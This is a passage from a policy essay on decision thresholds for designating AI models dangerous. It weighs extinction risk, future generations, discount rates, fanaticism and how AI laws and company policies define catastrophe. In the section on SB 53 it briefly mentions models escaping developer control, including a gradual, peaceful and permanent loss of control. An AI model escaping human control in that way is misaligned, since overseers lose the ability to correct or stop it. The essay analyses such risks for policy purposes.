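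Any constant hazard above zero makes the expected length of the future finite, but uncertainty about the hazard can make it infinite. Suppose every annual hazard h between 0% and 1% is equally likely. The expected number of years left is the average of 1/h over that range, which is infinite because hazards close to zero imply such long futures.

Setting a minimum hazard removes the infinity. With a minimum of 1 in 870,000 a year, the figure for natural causes used earlier, humanity can expect about 900 more years and q* is 0.11%. With a minimum of 1 in a billion, it can expect about 1,600 years and q* is 0.06%. The choice of minimum therefore makes little difference, though it would matter more to someone who thought hazards near zero especially likely.

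### Infinite losses on both sides

A false alarm can also threaten the long-term future, for example by delaying a technology that would have prevented some other catastrophe. If the future is infinitely valuable, both errors then cause an infinite loss, and K is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. Both choices have an infinite expected loss whether the model is 1% or 99% likely to be dangerous, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

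One response is to calculate K for a finite M and see what happens as M grows. Suppose that a false alarm costs $20 billion and also adds a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction. In billions of dollars,

K = (800 × M) / (20 + 8 × M).

The threshold is 3.4% when M is 1 and 1.1% when M is 26. It approaches 1% as M grows further, because the size of the future cancels out and the threshold depends only on the ratio between the chance of extinction from a miss (1 in 10,000) and the chance from a false alarm (1 in 1 million).

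This gives a usable answer, but the answer depends entirely on the chance that a false alarm causes extinction, which nobody can measure. q* approaches 50% if a false alarm is as likely to cause extinction as a miss, but 0.001% if the false alarm's chance is 1 in a billion.

### The dismal theorem

Economists encountered infinite expected losses in the debate over climate change. Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fairly ordinary assumptions can make it infinitely valuable to provide for a possible catastrophe, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

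Weitzman asks how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. If C is future consumption as a share of today's, the answer depends on the average of C^(−η), the expected marginal utility. Very poor futures count heavily in this average because an extra unit would do so much good in them.

Let y be the logarithm of C. If y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the average is finite:

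average of C^(−η) = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, and its true value may be much larger than those observations suggest. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the Student-t distribution has *fat tails*, so as outcomes get more extreme, their probability falls more slowly than exponentially.

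The average stays finite only if the probability falls fast enough to offset rising marginal utility. Suppose η is 2 and the probability falls with the tenth power of y. A drop to 1% of today's consumption is then about 1,000 times less likely than a drop to 10%. But a drop to 0.1% is only 58 times less likely than a drop to 1%, and a drop to 0.01% is only 18 times less likely than that. Each tenfold drop in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. Marginal utility therefore eventually rises faster than the probability falls, and the average is infinite. With more data, this happens at a lower level of consumption, but it still happens.

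Weitzman concluded that when losses could be unlimited, economists can't safely leave the worst cases out of their calculations, and that those cases may matter more than the discount rate. He did not think this meant society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. He thought the theorem applied less to asteroids, because past impacts show how rare large ones are. His list of other possible "nightmare scenarios" included "runaway computer systems", for which there is no such record.

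### Capping the loss

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) blamed the result on the assumption that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how unlikely it was to hit.

Nordhaus also pointed out that fat tails produce an infinite loss only if they are fat enough for the value of η. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and concluded that the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which is unusually high. However, he seems to have compared an exponent for cumulative probabilities with a condition on probability densities. Correcting this lowers the required η to 3, or to about 2.4 if only the very worst slumps count. National slumps are also weak evidence about a global catastrophe, in which no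 other country could help.

His better objection is that the theorem does not include a policy choice. An infinite expected loss is a reason to take a precaution only if the precaution would reduce that loss. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to how much to spend on asteroid defence. C_FN already accounts for this because it includes only the risk that designation would remove.

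In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) proposed capping marginal utility, because zero consumption usually means death and people do not treat death as infinitely bad. In his simple model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of T, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The table uses his formulas with an η of 2 to show the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, which would be 1 without warming.

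| Marginal utility stops rising when consumption has fallen by | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 99% | 13 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 298 |
| No cap | 13 | Infinite |

With the cap at 91%, the fat tail hardly matters, as Pindyck argued. But the other rows support Weitzman, who warned that a cap replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the cap is set.

Weitzman's own cap comes from how much people value avoiding the end of civilization. If avoiding it is worth 1,000 times a person's yearly consumption, his formula implies that people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of it. If avoiding it is worth 100 times yearly consumption, which is closer to an ordinary value of a statistical life, the figure is 33%.

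Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, tested whether the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide has a finite average in three climate models that the US government has used. They ran each model 100,000 times with different inputs. The average is finite in two of the models. In the third, there appears to be no finite average at low discount rates, because low rates give more weight to the distant years in which the damage is most uncertain. Whether very bad outcomes dominate the average can therefore depend on the discount rate as well as on how likely those outcomes are.

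### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Even a finite loss, however unlikely, can outweigh any certain, ordinary loss if it is large enough. Philosophers call this implication *fanaticism*. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also applies the term to good outcomes. For any good outcome, a fanatic would prefer a tiny chance of some far greater good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the best-known example *Pascal's mugging*, and Bostrom later turned it into a short dialogue. An unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward, produced by magic. The victim is almost certain the stranger is lying. But however unlikely the victim thinks the reward is, the stranger can promise one large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

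A developer that put no limit on M could be tricked in the same way. A competitor could claim that the developer's next model will destroy a future of a trillion years, and no test could lower the probability enough for the developer to ignore it.

Avoiding fanaticism is hard without accepting something else that seems wrong. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each later swap multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than a one in a billion trillion chance of working, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

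Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value risky prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up a sure thing for the final ticket. On a timid theory, some swap is a mistake because it adds a tiny risk, however much larger the prize is. On a non-transitive theory, every swap can be an improvement even though the last ticket is not better than the first.

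Tomi Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of recklessness and timidity. A reckless person borrows £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because their lottery ticket might win, while a timid person runs out of toilet paper because a car might hit them on the way to the shop.

### The costs of avoiding fanaticism

One response is to cap total value. Capping each person's wellbeing, as Jones does, is not enough, because the number of people can still grow without limit. But a cap on the total leads to timidity. If M can never exceed 3, a future of a thousand years counts the same as one of a billion years, and the developer would refuse to accept even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction to gain the extra time.

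A limit on total value can also make a choice depend on events it cannot affect. If the distant past contained enough happy lives to bring the total close to the limit, preventing extinction now would add little. Beckstead and Thomas use this kind of dependence to argue against timid theories.

Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon ignored chances below 1 in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested a cut-off of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the running example, the chance of extinction from a missed capability equals Buffon's cut-off and is 200 billion times Monton's. Weitzman objected to such cut-offs because a small, imprecise probability is still not zero.

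A decision-maker could also weight probabilities differently. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended rules that allow people to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. One such rule squares the probability of avoiding the worst outcome. This makes a small chance of an extremely good outcome less attractive, but it gives a small chance x of extinction a weight of 1 − (1 − x)², or about 2x, which lowers q* in the running example from 2.4% to 1.2%. To resist fanaticism about extinction, a rule would have to give tiny chances of disaster less than their normal weight, which is close to ignoring them.

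The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are bad enough to justify accepting it. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must at some point treat a tiny drop in probability as more important than any increase in the prize. In his "Indology" argument, people are unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, which nothing they do can change. If they reject fanaticism, they can end up preferring one option while knowing that they would prefer the other whatever archaeologists discovered.

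Russell replies that the general principles behind Wilkinson's argument, and behind Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant events, are inconsistent with fanaticism. More restricted versions of the principles support fanaticism, but Russell finds all the consistent positions very strange. The case for fanaticism is therefore too weak to oblige a developer that rejects its conclusions to accept them.

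Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a response to the story of the tickets. He thinks people can stop using formal decision theory when it leads to bad results, since they managed without it for most of history. That works well enough for an offer from the devil, but a developer that has to set its thresholds before seeing the test results still needs to decide in advance when to stop relying on the calculation.

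### Whether AI risk involves tiny probabilities

The total risk from AI is not tiny on most estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports a forecasting tournament held in late 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, which is still higher than the chance of some events people routinely insure against.

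The effect of a single designation is much smaller. A developer that leaves a model alone at a q of 2.4% accepts an avoidable 1 in 410,000 chance of extinction. People act on far smaller risks. Most wear a seat belt, for example, although an American's chance of dying on a ten-mile drive is roughly 1 in 10 million.

The probabilities become tiny only if M is enormous. With an M of 25,000, the developer would designate a model to avoid a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction. Someone who rejects fanaticism can therefore still accept the 2.4% threshold, which does not depend on future generations.

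Small risks also add up. If developers took no action on a thousand models, each just below the 2.4% threshold, the total avoidable risk would be about 1 in 410. If every developer ignored its own share as negligible, nobody would deal with the total. A *Summary* of the philosopher Petra Kosonen's work reports her argument that ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but doesn't refute longtermism.

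### When nobody can check the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to use in policy, even when they are not tiny. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids, but no comparable theory covers AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgment. In the tournament, the more worried AI experts gave estimates at least 100 times those of the least worried superforecasters.

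A good forecasting record doesn't show whose estimate of a rare risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who knows every probability exactly with one who also knows them but never gives an estimate below 1%. Reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare risks for a whole career without anyone finding out.

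Multiplying such an estimate by a vast future turns a small error into an enormous one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and oppose restricting AI development. One reader replied that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also do some good if it is high. The reply is fair, because a developer that doesn't designate a model also relies on a view about the risk, even if it never states a number.

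The objection applies more strongly to p, the chance that a missed capability leads to extinction, than to q. Tests provide at least some evidence about what a model can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's abilities and studying how people perform with its help. A developer that accepted their argument could leave out extinction and count only more familiar harms. In the earlier example, counting only a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 gave a threshold of 11%, though that calculation still required an assumption about how often a miss would cause a pandemic.

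### Avoiding the worst outcome

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk is scarce, and recommends that analysts also use methods that do not require probabilities. One such long-established method is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulation, because avoiding every worst case would make people worse off overall. He finds it more attractive when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, especially if avoiding that outcome costs little. But he warns that a precaution can also prevent "miracles", extraordinary benefits whose probability is just as uncertain.

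Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. Because it ignores probabilities, it has the same two problems as infinite stakes. In the running example, the worst outcome of leaving a model alone is the death of everyone, and the worst outcome of designating it is a loss of $20 billion. Under maximin, every model that could possibly be dangerous should therefore be designated. If a false alarm could also end in extinction, the two worst outcomes are equally bad, and maximin gives no reason to choose one option over the other.

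Maximin is more useful when a developer can rule out some possibilities and prepare only for the worst plausible probability, as Lashkari suggested. The developer would still have to defend the upper end of the range it considers plausible.

### Three limits in the running example

A developer that wants to give future generations some weight without letting them decide everything could cap M, ignore chances of extinction below some minimum, or limit what it spends on precautions. The table compares these three limits. For the spending limit, the developer is assumed to decide on 20 models a year, whose probabilities of being dangerous are 1%, 2% and so on up to 20%.

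| Limit | q*, M = 1 | q*, M = 26 | q*, M = 25,000 | q*, M unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| M capped at 3 | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Chances of extinction below 1 in 1 million ignored | 2.4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Precautions limited to $100 billion a year | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Capping M at 3 makes K at most 120, which gives the 0.8%. The cap also gives an answer when both errors threaten the future. If a false alarm adds a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction, as before, q* is 1.8%.

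No evidence favours a cap of 3 over a cap of 10, and a cap of 10 would lower the threshold to 0.25%. A cap of 3 amounts to assuming that humanity has only 80 more years, or to discounting future wellbeing by 1.25% a year, so anyone who objects to that discount rate should also object to the cap. But a cap always counts the deaths of people now alive in full, and a small change to the cap changes the threshold only slightly.

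A developer that ignores risks below a minimum probability must first decide which probability to compare with that minimum. The table uses q × 1/10,000, the chance that the model has the capability and that missing it leads to extinction. This is below 1 in 1 million whenever q is below 1%. With a minimum of 1 in 100,000, the developer would ignore the risk whenever q was below 10%, even though this could mean accepting nearly 80,000 expected deaths among people now alive. It could avoid this by applying the minimum only to the value of future generations, which would keep q* at 2.4%.

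The result also depends on how the developer groups its decisions. If ten models each have a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, each adds a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction, which is below the minimum of 1 in 1 million. Together they add 1 in 200,000, which is above it. A developer could therefore ignore the risk when deciding about one model at a time but would have to count it when setting a policy for the year.

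A spending limit has the advantage that testing always matters, because the developer has to find the models most likely to be dangerous. Pindyck's work suggests a reason to set one. If society faced twelve possible catastrophes and would pay 10% of GDP to avert each one on its own, averting them all would cost 120% of GDP.

The limit has to cover many decisions at once. If it applied to each model separately, a limit below $20 billion would rule out designating even a model that was certainly dangerous, and a higher one would have no effect. A yearly limit of $100 billion pays for five designations, so the developer designates only the models at 16% or above. Doubling the limit lowers the threshold to 11%.

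Both figures are far above the 2.4% that the lives of present people justify. At a limit of $100 billion, the developer would not designate a model with a 15% chance of being dangerous, although designation costs $20 billion and the expected loss without it is $120 billion. The developer would need a limit of at least $360 billion a year to designate every model with more than a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. $360 billion is less than 0.4% of world output.

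## What laws, regulators and developers count

A developer could look to official practice on these questions, but it offers plenty of guidance on discount rates and very little on extinction. Governments have long set yearly discount rates for evaluating projects such as roads, hospitals and flood defences. AI laws and company policies usually describe a catastrophe by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, with no allowance for people not yet born.

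### American discount rates

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Under the 2003 version, they calculate each result using two discount rates: 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. The Council of Economic Advisers (2017) reviewed these rates and found that real interest rates had fallen worldwide and that the evidence generally supported lower discount rates.

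In November 2023, the budget office replaced both rates with a single rate of 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, and the budget office withdrew it in February 2025. President Trump had ordered the return to the 2003 text. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* notes an objection that an order may not be enough to undo this kind of guidance, because a statute, the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, governs it.

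The 2003 circular allows agencies to add a test at a lower but still positive discount rate when a rule affects later generations. Otherwise, agencies discount the dollar value of lives at the same rates as money. Unless they also raise that value as incomes grow, they make the mistake described earlier, in which deaths a century away count for almost nothing.

### The British Green Book

The British government separates lives from money. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to its appraisal manual, the Green Book, gives the rate for money as

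0.5% pure time preference + 1% catastrophic risk + 1 × 2% growth discounting = 3.5%.

For effects on health or life, officials leave out the growth term and use 1.5%, because an extra year of life is worth no less to a richer person. Both rates fall after 30 years and again after 75, to allow for uncertainty. If a project's effects last more than 50 years, officials must repeat the calculation without pure time preference. HM Treasury describes the difference between the two results as an estimate of the wealth that pure time preference transfers from the future to the present.

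The 1% for catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. If all of it were a yearly chance of extinction, it would be ten times Stern's figure, and humanity could expect to last only another century. But the Treasury's figure includes disruption from natural disasters and a small premium for projects that pay off mainly in good times. HM Treasury also accepts in a policy paper that a high value means society should consume more in the near term. That is reasonable when assessing a railway that a disaster might destroy, but makes less sense for a project meant to prevent the disaster.

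An independent review, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), has since recommended a standard rate of 3%, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and a 1% risk premium. The 1% term is currently treated as an allowance for extinction, individual deaths and obsolete projects "in unspecified quantities". Freeman and Groom would keep it, but only to reflect the fact that most public projects bring their largest benefits when society is already doing well.

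Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 percentage points from the risk-free discount rate for the possibility of rare disasters, because a disaster that leaves survivors poor makes an extra pound more valuable to them. The possibility of extinction is a reason to raise the rate, because nobody would be left to spend the pound. An analyst therefore can't put both kinds of catastrophe into one term.

They recommend a discount rate of 1.5%, falling to 0.75% after 75 years, for projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness. They call such protection "social insurance". A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualifies.

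They would also end the separate rate for health. Officials would convert health benefits into money, raise their value by about 2% a year and then discount them like everything else. Applied to the running example, the old and proposed rules give these thresholds:

| Rule | q*, deaths in 10 years | q*, deaths in 30 years | q*, deaths in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | 4.7% | 16% | 96% |
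| US, 3% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 32% |
| US, 2% (withdrawn), held constant | 3.0% | 4.3% | 15% |
| UK rate for lives, early 2026 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| UK review, standard rate, value of life rising 2% a year | 2.7% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| UK review, social insurance rate, value of life rising 2% a year | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In the last row, a death a century from now counts about two and a half times as much as a death today. I doubt anyone intended this. The low rate assumes that society will be poor when the benefit arrives, while the rising value of life assumes that it will have become rich, so a department that used both would contradict itself.

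The University of York (2026) reports that the British government confirmed the cut in the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in its November Budget, and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The government also promised to review the rate every five years.

Freeman and Groom recommend that officials stop using a standard discount rate beyond 125 years, because small errors in it compound into enormous ones. Officials would instead directly compare wellbeing in different futures. They recommend the same for "transformational" projects, which may change the economy's growth rate. A decision about advanced AI could easily fall into this group, and officials would then have to decide for themselves how much later people count.

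They also recommend dropping the test without pure time preference. Officials would instead report undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. This is more open than hiding an ethical choice in a discount rate, but ministers would still have to decide how much weight to give each year's benefits.

The review's summary mentions extinction once, in a passage on nature that is probably about species. Freeman and Groom say that irreversible losses are better handled by "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open. The same idea applies to AI. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, just below the 2.4% threshold. Releasing it has an expected cost of $16 billion and designating it $19.6 billion, so release is the better choice under the rule. If the developer could instead wait a month, at a cost of $2 billion, for a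 test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the expected cost would fall to $5.6 billion. The developer loses that option if it releases the model first and can't take it back.

None of these rules determines the future multiplier, M. A discount rate sets how much a benefit to a later person counts, but not whether preventing that person's existence is a loss. If British officials chose to count the generations that would never be born and discounted their wellbeing at 1.5% throughout, M would be 2.7 and the threshold for an immediate extinction would be 0.9%. If they counted only deaths, the threshold would stay at 2.4%.

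### How AI laws and company policies define a catastrophe

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or other factors. The agreement did not give them a common measure of severity.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of a few causes, such as the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

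New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a minimum harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has no such floor. Every company covered by its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies set their own risk tiers, mainly by capability. The code also recognizes that irreversibility can make a risk more serious, which is about as close as any of these texts comes to considering the long-term future.

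Company policies vary too, and only some put a number on harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds in its 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 are instead defined by what a model can do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to severe harm but also gives no number.

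| Law or policy | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A possible cause, if harm passes the floor |
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Covers some crimes by models acting alone |
| EU code, 2025 | No number | No number | A separate risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | No separate floor |
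| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No number | No number | Covered under misalignment |

None of these thresholds has a separate category for extinction, a discount rate or a term for future people. The money figures are poor guides to the value of a life. California's minimums for casualties and for financial damage would be equivalent if each death or injury were worth $20 million, while OpenAI's would be equivalent at roughly $100 million. The drafters presumably wanted two signs of a very large disaster and did not intend to set a dollar value on a life.

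### One floor for very different disasters

Any risk above a fixed threshold triggers the same duty, whether it could kill a thousand people or everyone. This works well when the duty is easy to meet. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their safety policies, describe their assessments and report serious incidents, and those requirements are reasonable at a threshold of 50 deaths.

It works badly when the duty is a designation that costs $20 billion. At $1 million per life, a missed capability would have to be certain to kill 20,000 people to cost as much as a false alarm. If it were certain to kill 1,000, K, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, would be 0.05, and the developer should designate only when at least 95% sure that the model has the capability. If a miss instead carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction, K would be 40, even counting only people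 alive today.

A company that delays a model because it might kill "thousands" is therefore probably worried about much more than thousands. It can use the floor to identify which models to examine. To decide how much evidence should stop a release, it also needs to know how far the harm could exceed the floor, which the definitions don't require it to assess.

California's wording also leaves a gap, because a model could escape human control gradually, without any single incident that kills 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes a death or injury, but a peaceful and permanent loss of control could meet neither test. For anyone who thinks an existential catastrophe need not kill many people, this omission is more serious than the lack of a discount rate.

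### "Imminent" risk as a time limit

Some legal duties depend on how soon the harm might come. Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Imminence shortens the deadline here, but a less urgent incident still counts.

The effect would be much greater if a government could block a model only after showing that a catastrophe was imminent. Suppose a court took "imminent" to mean within two years. In an earlier example, the catastrophe was equally likely to come in 2 years or in 50, and q* was 2.4% without discounting. The time limit would exclude half the expected deaths and raise q* to 4.8%. If every death would come after ten years, none would count, and the government could not block the model even if it knew the model was dangerous.

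Such a cutoff amounts to a discount rate of zero for two years and an infinite rate afterwards. Few people would defend that on ethical grounds, but it may be a sensible limit on officials' power when forecasts are unreliable.

Courts could read "imminent" to cover harms that come later. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the US Supreme Court accepted that a threat must exist now, although people may not feel its effects until later. On that reading, publishing the weights of a dangerous model could create an imminent risk even if nobody misused it for years, since the developer can't recall them. The government would have more trouble showing an imminent risk from a model still in training. Lawmakers who want to cover slow harms could remove the doubt by stating that a present danger qualifies even if the deaths would come later.

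### Limits that tighten with the size of an accident

Other industries set numerical limits on risk but account for the size of a disaster in different ways. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. This category of failure is defined without regard to how many people are on board.

In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk equals the chance of extinction. If all the danger in the running example fell within one year, leaving a model alone would be broadly acceptable only when q was below 1%. That limit is stricter than 2.4%, but it would be the same if the model threatened one person instead of 8 billion.

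Dutch nuclear rules do take account of numbers. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the highest acceptable yearly chance is

10⁻⁵ / N².

An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely.

| Deaths | Highest yearly chance | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
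| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹³ |

For the last row, N is 800 million and N² is 6.4 × 10¹⁷. If the limit had applied since the Big Bang, the total chance of such an accident would be about 1 in 5 trillion. The risk of extinction from asteroids is roughly 600 trillion times the limit. A developer in the running example could leave a model alone only if its q were below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, which no test could show.

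This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Its result comes entirely from an aversion that grows with the size of the accident, so a near-zero limit on extinction risk doesn't necessarily reflect a total view. A developer that used the Dutch rule and then multiplied the loss by M might also count one concern twice, if people fear large accidents partly because society can't easily recover from them.

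The rule was never meant for 8 billion deaths, and it gives odd results even for accidents of ordinary size. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing ten people and another has a 1-in-100-million yearly chance of killing a thousand. The first just meets the limit and the second exceeds it tenfold, even though the first causes ten times as many expected deaths. There may be good reasons to prefer scattered deaths to concentrated ones, such as the strain on hospitals or the loss of a whole community, but it is harder to see why the weight of those reasons should keep growing with the square of the death toll.

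A fixed limit also doesn't account for the harm that meeting it can cause. A country that rejects a reactor can generate electricity some other way. But if a false alarm about AI delays medical progress or increases some other danger, the developer has to compare two risks, and a limit on only one of them can lead to the worse choice.

### What voters would accept

The official rules could give future people more weight, but Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments could not go as far as treating the loss of all later generations as overwhelmingly bad. If that view guided spending, almost any cut in existential risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today.

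They think the sacrifices would be real. A government could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents lived in isolation, ready to restart civilization. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Strict limits on technology could also deprive people of new cures. A government that tried this would lose most of its support, so the policy could not last even if it were right.

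Shulman and Thornley's alternative starts with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already justifies far more spending on catastrophes than governments now do. US agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, so the approach would not require a new method. Shulman and Thornley expect their alternative to lower existential risk by almost as much as the extreme policy would, because the best precautions save enough present lives to justify their cost.

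They also expect later precautions to achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research could halve the first chance and better monitoring could halve the second. Either precaution alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but the second one adopted would cut it by only 0.25.

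The running example partly supports Shulman and Thornley. The developer has 20 models, whose chances of being dangerous run from 1% to 20%. At the 2.4% threshold, it designates 18 of them and removes almost 99% of the avoidable risk. Counting future people could add only the other two. But if there were also 1,000 models with a 1% chance each, they would together carry nearly five times as much risk as the original 20, and cost-benefit analysis would leave all of it in place. Designating them would cost $20 trillion, the kind of expense Shulman and Thornley think voters would refuse.

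### Paying for a moral commitment

Cost-benefit analysis can still give future people some weight by counting what people alive today would pay to benefit them, which Shulman and Thornley call *altruistic willingness to pay*. They draw on the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people suffer a loss when governments ignore their moral commitments, and that officials should measure this loss by what people would pay to avoid it. In one precedent, the US Department of Justice counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

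If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. The $5 figure is illustrative and doesn't come from a survey.

The same idea gives a value for M. In the running example, designating a dangerous model removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of death for each person, which is worth $100 at $1 million per life. If people would pay a further amount A for the sake of later generations, then

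M = 1 + A/$100.

| Extra payment per person, A | M | q* |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 2.4% |
| $5 | 1.05 | 2.3% |
| $100 | 2 | 1.2% |
| $2,500 | 26 | 0.1% |

A small payment barely changes the threshold. For M to reach 26, the value the total view gives at a 0.1% discount rate, the average person in the world would have to give up a substantial part of a year's income to avert a single 1-in-10,000 risk.

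One objection to counting altruism is that people who care about their neighbours' benefits also care about their neighbours' taxes, so officials who count only the first concern will approve too much. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations won't pay for the refuges, so there is no matching cost to leave out. Another objection is that charities should provide the refuges. But many people would contribute only if others did too, which a government can ensure.

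They want people who care about the long future to accept this arrangement permanently, in private as well as in public. Such people may try to persuade voters to pay more, but should not press governments to go beyond what voters will pay, even once every justified precaution is funded. Otherwise the public would have reason to suspect that the moderate policy was only a first step, and might reject it too.

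### Replies on behalf of people with no vote

But future people have no vote and no money to offer. Past electorates would have paid little to protect people in their colonies, and that was no measure of how much those people mattered. Koessler and colleagues mention consent as another possible test of acceptable risk, but people who don't yet exist can't give it.

Shulman and Thornley can answer that they are describing what a democratic government can sustain and leaving open how bad extinction is. They also think there are moral reasons to respect fellow citizens' preferences. This answer suits a finance ministry, but it is less helpful to a private developer, which nobody elected and which may impose a risk on people in every country. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set acceptable levels of risk, but a developer still has to choose a threshold where no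 regulator has set one.

Democracies also bind themselves on behalf of later people. A 2015 law in Wales created a commissioner for future generations. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. Voters have tolerated both. However, these protections assume that later people will exist and concern how they will live, so they give little guidance on how bad extinction would be.

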